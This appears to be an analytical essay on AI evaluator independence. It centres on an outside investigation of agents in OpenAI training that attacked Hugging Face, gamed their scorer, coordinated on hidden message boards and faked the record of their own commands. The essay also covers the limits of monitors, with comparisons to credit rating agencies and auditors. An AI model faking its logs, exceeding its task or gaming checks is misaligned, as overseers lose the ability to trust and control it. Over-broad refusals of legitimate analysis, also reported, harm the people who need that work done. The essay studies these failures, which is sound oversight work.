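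All three problems matter most when Sol flagged nothing. A person could check a flagged action by opening the transcript, but when Sol flagged none, there was no particular transcript to check. The conclusion that agents very rarely tried to deceive people rests largely on Sol's sweeps. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and the company's monitoring had found nothing notable by then, but this support came from the developer.

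Sol is known to have missed deception at least once. Some agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. An early sweep for deception missed this. A later sweep aimed at tampering, with some follow-up work, found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. It still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators saw only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they point out that better fakes would have been harder to see.

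### What the first transcripts left out

Even a perfect summary covers only the records that the summariser receives. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received about 200. OpenAI's search for signs of the break-in was a sensible way to learn how it happened, but it tended to leave out what the agents did the rest of the time.

| Visit | Data | State of the investigation at the end |
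|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then about 285. About 150,000 message-board entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | The team could draw no confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 transcripts and the full message board | It understood the main kinds of message and the agents' reasoning about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts, including the new set of 1,196 | It had found the faked commands, the large group projects and the agent that organised many of them |

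(The 1.2 million entries are far more than the number of messages because agents split their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.)

On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, because collecting everything would have taken much more time. To measure one of the gaps, the team then drew 100 messages at random. It found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only 3 of those 15 to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced 6. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

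OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the agent activity. It told the team this on August 12 and invited them back to study a more complete set. The new set, selected based on use of the message board, contained 1,074 transcripts from the unreleased model and 122 from Sol.

Access to nearly all the transcripts let the investigators see who had written and read particular messages, which changed their account considerably. They learned that the attack had grown out of a larger effort to trick the scorer, in which hundreds of agents worked on separate projects. One agent had sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents had deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Greenblatt says the team learned of the faked commands, the organising agent and the broad structure of the projects only on this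 last visit, and fully understood many of these only on its final day.

Before relying on the larger set, the team repeated its completeness test. It drew another 100 messages at random and told a Sol agent to find the exact point where an agent wrote each one. Sol found that point for 93 messages. For another six, it found an agent that had probably written the message or the script that sent it, and it could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

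This was a much safer task to give Sol than describing an agent's motives, because each match is a specific line in a transcript that a person can check. A false match would give false reassurance, but a missed match would only make the data look less complete than they are. The team also tested its reconstructed times by hiding times it already knew and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, although the estimates were less reliable where a transcript contained few known times.

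The test could not detect agents that never wrote on the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software system. The investigators thought this estimate was plausible but did not examine it carefully. They also found agents communicating outside that system, though apparently not much.

OpenAI's terms excluded other evidence. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope. The terms also ruled out examining whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced this behaviour. The investigators could not run the unreleased model, so they could not test an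 explanation by changing the agents' situation and seeing what they did. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access as well.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Sol was reading about copies of itself and about another model from the same company, so it might have favoured them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong version of this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated the same action both in the conversation where it had just taken that action and in a new conversation where the researchers had pasted it in.

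When models rated code in a new conversation, they scored a working piece of code above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when a model rated its own code in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Mostly, the models began rating faulty code too highly. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw when it worked in the original conversation. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

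Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the action came from another model. In the Hugging Face investigation, the analysis agents were reading finished transcripts rather than continuing their own conversations, and most of the transcripts came from a different model, so this kind of bias probably explains little of Sol's leniency. However, Khullar and colleagues used short, simple cases and did not test a model that had just read a huge transcript in which another agent explained itself.

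Models can also favour text from their own developer's other models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured this preference separately from the quality of the answers. GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families' answers higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, but two older Claude models hardly did, and one small Llama model marked its own down.

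The effect can be small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much more often a judge preferred its own family's text than the other judges did. The difference was 3.8 percentage points for a Gemma model and 2.6 for a Llama model. A bias of that size could matter in close calls but would hardly hide an obvious theft of credentials. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own family even when they follow a written rubric, so detailed instructions may not remove the bias. All these experiments measured scores and ratings. None tested how a model summarises misconduct by another model in its family, which is closer to what Sol did.

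### Raw reasoning and summaries of it

Some of the investigators' best evidence came from the agents' raw written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that models that misbehave often state openly in their reasoning what they are doing, so a reader can catch things that the actions alone would not reveal. In the Hugging Face transcripts, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended task, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. A summary that mentioned only the attack would omit the evidence that the agent knew the attack was out of bounds.

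Reading the reasoning behind an answer can also make a model a worse judge of it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports an experiment in which small monitoring models judged whether an answer broke a set of rules, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning included. With the reasoning, the monitors missed some violations they had caught without it, and this happened more often as training made the reasoning more self-justifying. When Sol described the malicious code change, it too seems more likely to have been persuaded by the agent's story than to have favoured its own work.

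*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes the general point that readable reasoning helps only if the monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. An evaluator could have one model summarise an agent's actions alone and another summarise the actions and reasoning together, then send any disagreements to a person. This would take more computing, but it would direct human attention to places where the agent's reasoning may have swayed the second model.

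The public saw much less of the reasoning than the investigators did. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty. They paraphrased others and labelled the paraphrases. They also marked phrases whose meaning they were unsure of, and left out one excerpt because a paraphrase would have implied more certainty than they had. Readers can see which excerpts were paraphrased, but they cannot check the original words to judge whether the agent meant something else.

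OpenAI's redactions included some figures on transcript length and the agents' budgets, and details of how often the agents' computing environments had restarted. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave other feedback, and the team made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

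In a footnote, the investigators say that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. Their disclosure was unusually candid, but readers still cannot tell which passages this concern affected, and some critics dispute that the investigation was independent at all.

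OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The outside investigators had not seen it before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that the outside assessment informed its analysis, so where the two reports agree, they are not fully independent sources.

### Would another developer's model have done better?

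Another company's model would probably have made about as many mistakes, though perhaps different ones. The best evidence comes from a second incident, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472* in early September, in which researchers discovered another message board used by OpenAI agents, this time on a public wiki. The researchers released their data, and *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark built from it. Twelve models were given the logs and each was asked to write a report on what had happened. Their scores depended mostly on how many of 38 findings from the human investigation they recovered.

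Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest, at 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.6% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 45.4%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to report. Sol was therefore one of the better investigators available, even though it recovered only about half of what people had found. Giving Sol two hours instead of ten minutes raised its score from 29% to 48.6%.

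The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is weak evidence of a real difference between them. A Claude model graded the reports, so even a slight preference for Claude models could account for some of the gap. Opus 5 also refused to continue partway through all three of its two-hour runs, and the older Opus 4.8 took over.

When the models had to explain where the agents came from, OpenAI's models were much less likely than the others to suggest that an AI company had been running them internally. To test whether OpenAI's models were favouring their own developer, the researchers changed the names in the logs so that the agents seemed to be Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still seldom suggested this explanation. Sol did so somewhat more often with the altered logs, 24% of the time against 15%, but the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own developer. One of them put the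 chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who used only OpenAI's models would have been less likely to get the correct explanation.

So a second developer's model is worth using even if it is no more accurate overall, but using one would have been difficult in July. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused every request in the benchmark, so it would probably have refused to analyze the Hugging Face transcripts, which were full of real hacking. OpenAI could switch off the safeguards on its own model, but not on a competitor's. It would also have been reluctant to send a thousand complete transcripts to a competitor's servers. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided both problems, though its analysis would probably have been weaker.

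A cheaper option would have been to use a second model only on the questions where Sol found nothing, such as whether agents had tried to deceive people. If the second model also found nothing, that would not have proved that nothing had happened, but a disagreement would have given the investigators a specific passage to read.

The benchmark leaves out part of what made the real investigation difficult, because the models it tested received a fixed set of logs that already contained the answers. At OpenAI, the three investigators had to realize that their transcripts might be incomplete, find a way to measure what was missing, and persuade the company to provide it. One researcher who helped build the benchmark guesses, from experience with coding agents, that models are not very good at asking for more information.

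## When does reliance on the developer amount to capture?

Almost every outside evaluator depends on a developer for something, such as early access to a model or records that only the company keeps. Dependence means only that the evaluator needs what the developer supplies. An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it also stands to gain from a mild finding. It is captured when it can no longer reach or publish a finding that the developer would not accept.

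These conditions can occur separately. A government institute with a public budget may depend completely on a developer's records and gain nothing from being lenient. A consultant hoping for the developer's next contract has a conflict of interest even if it builds all its own tests. A captured evaluator may be honest, if it never receives the records that would have changed its conclusions.

A contract that lets the developer veto a report, as in some of METR's reviews for Anthropic, gives the developer the power to capture the evaluator. Capture occurs if the developer uses the veto to block an unwelcome finding, or if the evaluator softens the finding because it expects a veto. An evaluator has some protection if it can tell the public about a blocked report.

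The rating agencies were probably not captured in this sense before 2008. An arranger could not stop an agency from deciding that a tranche deserved a BBB, and the agencies downgraded thousands of securities in 2007. Arrangers may have had more control over publication, because an agency was typically paid only if the issuer went ahead with the rating. Agencies also very rarely published ratings that no issuer had asked for, but that was mostly their own choice. Dependence and a conflict of interest can evidently do a lot of harm without capture.

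### Five questions about a supplied input

Nearly all evaluators depend on developers, so it is more useful to ask about each input than about the evaluator as a whole. The questions are who selected the input, whether the evaluator can replace it, whether anyone can check it, whether the developer gains from an error in it, and whether the evaluator discloses relying on it.

The table applies these questions to two inputs that METR has used: OpenAI's Codex harness in a capability test, and the information behind METR's September 2026 assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research.

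| Question | Codex harness | Scores and answers about Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected it? | OpenAI built it, but METR decides whether to use it | Anthropic supplied the scores and answered the questions |
| Can the evaluator replace it? | Yes, with METR's own harnesses | Only a small part, in ten business days |
| Can anyone check it? | Yes, the code is public and METR can compare results | Public benchmarks, after release. Answers about internal matters, hardly at all |
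| Does the developer gain from an error? | Yes, if the harness makes a dangerous model look weak | Yes, if the information makes the model look weaker than it is |
| Is the reliance disclosed? | Yes | Yes |

Codex is close to harmless here, because METR can run another harness and keep the higher result.

METR's reliance on Anthropic's information is serious because an error could favour the company, and METR could check or replace little of the material in time. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR wrote the first draft and signed off on the final version. METR discloses all this, and that the work was unpaid, which lets readers decide how much weight to give the assessment but does not make Anthropic's answers more accurate. None of this amounts to capture, because nothing suggests that METR would have had to sign a text it disagreed with.

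The question about who gains from an error needs a separate answer for each claim, even when the harness is the same.

### How honest raters produce a flattering rating

A seller can get an inflated rating without anyone lying if it sees raters' opinions before choosing a rater. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former Moody's chief, as saying that a bank that disagreed with Moody's could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor".

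Suppose three agencies rate the same security. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The most favourable of the three is too favourable unless all three happen to err on the harsh side, which has a probability of one in eight. If the true value is $\mu$ and a higher score is better, the expected value of the best score is

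$$E[\max(X_1,X_2,X_3)]=\mu+\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma\approx\mu+0.85\,\sigma.$$

With two agencies the excess is $0.56\,\sigma$. With one it is zero, so the bias comes entirely from the seller's choice.

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the bias only became obvious much later. Skreta and Veldkamp think more complex securities were the trigger. Suppose a pool will lose 5% of its value. If the pool is simple, the agencies' estimates might have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the lowest of three would average about 4.7%. An issuer would gain little by shopping around for the lowest estimate. If the pool is so complex that the standard deviation is 2 points, the lowest estimate would average about 3.3%. Shopping around is then worthwhile because the estimates are less precise, even though the agencies are no less honest.

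The 0.85 figure assumes that the agencies make unrelated mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because they use similar data, the excess falls to $0.42\,\sigma$. But the agencies would then often make the same mistakes, and a second opinion would do little to reveal them.

Investors could correct for ratings shopping if they knew which agencies had seen a deal. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

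AI developers could shop for auditors in the same way. A company that must choose an external auditor could talk to several and hire the one whose methods seem least likely to cause trouble, even if all of them are competent and sincere. There are currently few established evaluators, and their reports differ too much to rank like credit grades, so shopping is probably harder for developers than it was for arrangers.

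### Reputation and competition

The usual defence of issuer-pays was that an agency would not risk its reputation for a single fee. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when that defence fails. In the model, an agency studies an investment and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy it. Some investors see through inflated ratings and others take them at face value. The agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults.

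In a simplified version of the trade-off, an inflated rating earns the agency a fee of \$1 million, and being caught would cost it \$50 million in future business. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected cost is \$2.5 million, so an honest rating is more profitable. In a boom, when few borrowers default, the chance might be 1%. The expected cost is then only \$500,000, so the same agency with the same reputation would profit from inflating the rating. Bolton and his co-authors point to evidence that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

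They also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it large or repeated business. More accurate credit models do not clearly help, because they make inflated ratings easier to detect later but also make good ratings more valuable to sell.

Their most surprising result is that two rating agencies can be worse than one, because the issuer can hide the worse rating. A second agency would add information if investors saw both ratings. Suppose honest agencies mistake a bad product for a good one 20% of the time. A bad product then has a 20% chance of a good rating from a single agency, and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two independent agencies.

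Real markets offer some support. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's rise as a competitor to S&P and Moody's in corporate bonds in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* In industries where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more favourable, tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. Fitch did not gain share at random, so something else about those industries may have contributed. But better information about the companies would not explain the weaker predictions of default.

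Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that agencies rating CDOs adjusted their results upward when a competitor was more lenient. Shopping alone cannot explain why an agency would change its own ratings, so the finding suggests that agencies were also catering to issuers. An analyst can do this without feeling dishonest, because an assumption looks reasonable once a competitor has accepted it. The analyst would also have to justify rejecting the assumption to a client and a manager, but would seldom have to justify accepting it.

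### Can the need for access work like a fee?

An evaluator that takes no money may still want future access, and the risk of losing it could in principle discourage a harsh finding just as the risk of losing a fee could. The evaluator also has few developers to turn to. Bolton and his co-authors cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals, which already gave each arranger considerable influence. METR had only four participants when it assessed the risks of AI agents working inside frontier companies in early 2026.

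METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the effect. METR's need for good relationships with companies, which also affected the Hugging Face report, influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have withdrawn without the public knowing, at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

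Leaving out weak and marginal claims is good practice, and it creates bias only if flattering claims face a lower standard. Suppose an evaluator has ten favourable and ten unfavourable observations, and half of each group are solid. If it publishes all the favourable ones but only the solid unfavourable ones, readers see twice as much good news as bad, even though each omission is defensible. METR does not describe using such a double standard, and it stands by its conclusions. But the risk is real, because concern for relationships gave it a reason to omit only unfavourable claims.

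The option to leave silently could also have led to something like rating shopping, although all four named participants stayed. If a company had disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would have seen an assessment of only the remaining companies and might have thought the industry safer than it was.

The threat of losing access probably puts less pressure on an evaluator than the threat of losing fees puts on a rating agency, but it could still affect borderline decisions. Donors pay METR's salaries, so nobody would immediately lose a job if one developer cut off access, and METR could still test that developer's models after release. Developers also want credible evaluators, and expelling one after a harsh report would look bad if the public found out.

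An evaluator may gain from alarming findings. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post critical of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, argues that presenting an old problem as new and invisible to outsiders helps justify deeper access and a permanent role for the evaluator. Donors who worry about AI may also be more interested in bad news. An evaluator could therefore exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be lenient toward the company that gave it access.

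### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company. He compared this to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, whereas bank supervisors work for a government and a bank cannot send them away. Gyges also doesn't think "regulatory capture" is the right term, because METR was never a regulator and, in Gyges's view, was never independent.

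Part of the case concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside from work on Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

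Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. This explains the ties, and expertise is a good reason to hire such people, but neither point makes it easier to write a harsh report about a friend's work. Contractors with fewer friends at the labs are available, but many work for paying clients, which creates the same conflict of interest that rating agencies had.

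Gyges's argument about money is more mixed. Gyges estimates that the free model use METR accepts from developers is worth millions of dollars. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that uses free tokens this way would lose more than the ability to test one company's models if the supply stopped. It could buy tokens instead, but a nonprofit might struggle to afford them.

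Gyges also traces a \$10 million grant to METR from a RAND Corporation programme back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR but says there is no proof of this. The donors' stake in Anthropic gives METR an indirect financial link to one of the companies it assesses, which readers should know about, but it would not give Anthropic control of the grant even if Gyges's suspicion is correct.

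A small staff makes an evaluator dependent on the developer more than loyal to it. METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. A team that small has to rely on summaries and selected records, even if everyone on it is willing to criticize the developer.

Other critics think evaluations may help developers even when the evaluators are honest. A published assessment can make a company look supervised when no law requires it to act on the result, and it can leave outsiders to prove that a system is dangerous when the company should have to prove that it is safe. Supporters of evaluations reply that any future law requiring tests will need people who already know how to run them. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on whether such laws are passed.

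Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but the free tokens make it harder to say METR doesn't depend on the company operationally. Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Several evaluators would be harder to capture than one, provided that Anthropic cannot choose which of their findings the public sees.

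OpenAI's policy is never to tie an assessor's pay to the result. This has some support in a model by Bolton et al., in which paying the fee in advance, whatever the rating, removes the incentive to inflate it. However, the policy does not remove an assessor's wish to be hired again.

### Have evaluators published findings that developers disliked?

METR has published several findings that a developer would rather not see. In May 2026 it criticized Anthropic's report on automated research. In November it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge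 or permission. It added that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to stop.

The *Frontier Risk Report* is the best evidence against capture, because the four companies could comment on a draft and remove their own non-public information but could not veto the result. The May review is weaker evidence, since Anthropic did have a veto. Anthropic tolerated serious criticism of its reasoning, but readers cannot tell how it would have responded if METR had also called the risk unacceptable.

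More access does not always give the public more evidence, a problem reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic is an example. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but it can also justify removing a great deal of embarrassing material, and only METR and Anthropic can judge how often it did.

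### What would show capture?

Four kinds of fact would be good evidence of capture.

| Fact that would show capture | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| A developer blocked an adverse conclusion | No known case. Developers have removed supporting evidence and METR has disclosed this |
| An evaluator softened a conclusion to keep its access | Not established. METR left out some unflattering claims but describes them as weak or marginal |
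| A developer cut off an evaluator because of a harsh finding | No known case. Anthropic gave METR more access in the months after its critical May review |
| A developer buried one evaluator's finding and published a milder one | No known case |

The public record therefore shows dependence, and METR's own statements show a conflict of interest that affected some of its decisions, but the record does not show capture.

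The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because successful capture would leave few traces. Under the contract extracts OpenAI has published, the agreement's terms, the assessor's own work product and the output of unreleased models are all confidential. An assessor bound by such terms could need OpenAI's permission even to explain why it had published nothing. METR has obtained better terms for some of its work, but smaller evaluators may not have the standing to insist on them.

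A finding that is too mild is also hard to recognise when nobody agrees on how to reach the right one. Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Unlike an AAA rating, an evaluator's finding of "low" risk usually has no published number to compare it with.

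One could look for bias by comparing the reports an evaluator writes with a company's cooperation to those it writes about the same company without it. This comparison is not yet possible with METR's evaluations. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The three without any company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, so any difference in tone could reflect differences between the models.

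## How can an evaluator check what it has been given?

Financial auditors also get most of the invoices, ledgers and bank statements they read from the company they are auditing. Unlike the rating agencies before 2008, auditors have to test this material before relying on it. Most of their tests have an equivalent in AI evaluation.

### What auditors must test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, treats information from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than information from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. An auditor who uses information the company produced should test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them.

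A newer rule covers outside information that the company gives the auditor electronically, such as a PDF of a bank statement. The auditor should find out where the company got the information and how the company handled it, then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

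Auditors can't treat what a company's staff tell them as sufficient evidence by itself. By this standard, a developer's attestation that its transcripts are unredacted would only be a starting point. Auditors also can't draw conclusions about all of a company's transactions from a few they selected for looking suspicious.

The PCAOB has rules for auditors who rely on a specialist employed by the company they are auditing, such as a property valuer. The auditor should assess the specialist's skill and the company's influence over the specialist, and should test the data and assumptions the specialist used. The more influence the company has, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence should be. A developer's model that summarises transcripts for an evaluator is in much the same position as this specialist.

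Auditors check some facts by asking an outsider directly, which they call confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* covers this for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The auditor chooses what to confirm, writes to the bank or customer, and receives the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor should ask the sender to resend it directly, and should treat the request as unanswered if nothing arrives. The auditor can't route requests through an intermediary whose controls the company could override.

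The wording of a request also affects how strong the evidence is. Asking a bank to fill in a balance may give better evidence than asking it to agree with a figure. Asking it to reply only if the figure is wrong gives much weaker evidence, because silence may mean that nobody read the letter. An evaluator interviewing a developer's staff could likewise ask what they observed rather than whether they agree with the company's account.

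### Wirecard's missing bank accounts

In June 2020, the large German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to the European markets regulator, ESMA. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for a decade.

Wirecard had said that much of the money was at OCBC Bank in Singapore, controlled by a trustee. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that EY did not check with OCBC directly between 2016 and 2018, and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

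EY came close to discovering the problem in 2016, according to The Irish Times (2023). When the trustee's first reply did not support Wirecard's figures, Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. The same day, the trustee sent Wirecard an email confirming €150 million. Under current US rules, an auditor should ask the trustee to resend its reply directly to the auditor and find out why the two answers differ. Those rules did not apply to this German audit, but an accounting professor told the Financial Times that guidelines already required auditors to control the delivery of confirmations.

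Even a direct reply from the trustee might have repeated the same false statement, so EY needed to ask the bank. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, testified that in later years he had forged the trustee's confirmations.

The accounting firm KPMG was more cautious when Wirecard's supervisory board hired it to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) says that only the trustee's confirmations supported about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts. KPMG could match another €85 million to bank statements, though these came from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary. It also had bank confirmations for the end of 2019, addressed to Wirecard's auditor, EY, but would not vouch for them until it heard from the banks directly. In June 2020, banks in the Philippines told EY that the paperwork EY had seen for accounts there was "spurious".

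Wirecard also gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. In an unfinished analysis, KPMG found no significant reason to doubt they were authentic, but no number of company records could prove that a bank was holding the money. An evaluator should be careful for the same reason when a developer supplies a thousand consistent transcripts.

EY said that even the most robust audit might not uncover a fraud like this. But Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits and fined the audit firm €500,000, a decision that was open to appeal. A Munich court is due to give its verdict in the criminal case on January 14, 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

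AI evaluators often have no outside party like OCBC to ask, because the developer holds the model, the training records and the transcripts. But Hugging Face presumably had its own server records of the July attack, and a cloud company may know how much computing power a developer used.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could give an evaluator one version of a model and release another, perhaps only because it kept training the model after the test. Rerunning the tests after release can reveal the difference, but comparing the results is difficult.

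Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how to detect whether a company has secretly replaced an advertised model with a cheaper one. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The same method could tell entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because it can seldom give its exact version and a hidden instruction can make it give a false name. A model's probabilities for each possible next word are better evidence, but some companies do not provide them.

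The opposite mistake is to accuse an honest developer. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested services that did run the open model Qwen3.5-27B, but with different legitimate settings, such as reasoning switched off. Comparing the services only with the default settings led to 68.6% of them being wrongly rejected. Comparing them with all nine permitted configurations reduced this to 1.4%. Collecting more data made the first method worse, because the extra data strengthened the evidence for a harmless difference.

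An evaluator should ask the developer for a list of permitted settings, keep its own test prompts private, and run them again after release. Privacy matters because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a company can recognise well-known test questions and send them to a different model. But Lu and colleagues rely on a reference they know to be genuine, either public weights or the developer's own service. Before release, an evaluator has only the developer's service, which is what it wants to check. If the model is never released outside the company, the evaluator will have no public version to compare it with later.

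Special hardware that certifies which software is running would give stronger proof, but the developer would have to install it.

### Drawing a random sample

An evaluator can estimate how common a problem is by drawing its own random sample from all the records. The developer fixes a numbered list of every run in the period, then the evaluator picks numbers at random and asks for those runs. If the developer knew the numbers before it finished the list, it could keep awkward runs out of the sample. OpenAI selected the first Hugging Face transcripts itself, so they were not a random sample.

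Suppose a fraction $p$ of the records contain an error, meaning whatever problem the evaluator is looking for. The chance that $n$ random records contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

An evaluator that finds no errors in 60 records can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. If it finds none in 300 records, the bound is about 1%.

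Even a small sample is usually enough to find common problems. The Hugging Face investigators eventually found faked commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A random sample of 60 transcripts would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of those 96. But the reader would also have had to recognise the fake, which Sol's first search failed to do. If a reader notices only half of the errors, 300 records in which the reader found no errors would support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate, rather than 1%.

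Random samples often miss rare events. If one transcript in a thousand contains a serious act of sabotage, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such transcript. An evaluator looking for rare but dangerous behaviour also needs targeted searches, although those can't show how common the behaviour is.

If three people would need more than seven years to read all the Hugging Face transcripts, they would still need about four months to read a sample of 60. Evaluators will probably have to sample short passages rather than whole transcripts, even though passages are harder to understand out of context.

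Passages also introduce another statistical problem, because errors tend to cluster. An agent that fakes one command will probably fake more, so ten passages from one transcript tell the evaluator less than ten passages from different transcripts. If the evaluator takes $m$ passages from each transcript, and the correlation between errors in the same transcript is $\rho$, the sample is worth roughly

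$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent passages. The table shows what happens when an evaluator reads 300 passages, ten from each of 30 transcripts, and finds nothing wrong.

| Correlation within a transcript | Equivalent independent passages | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
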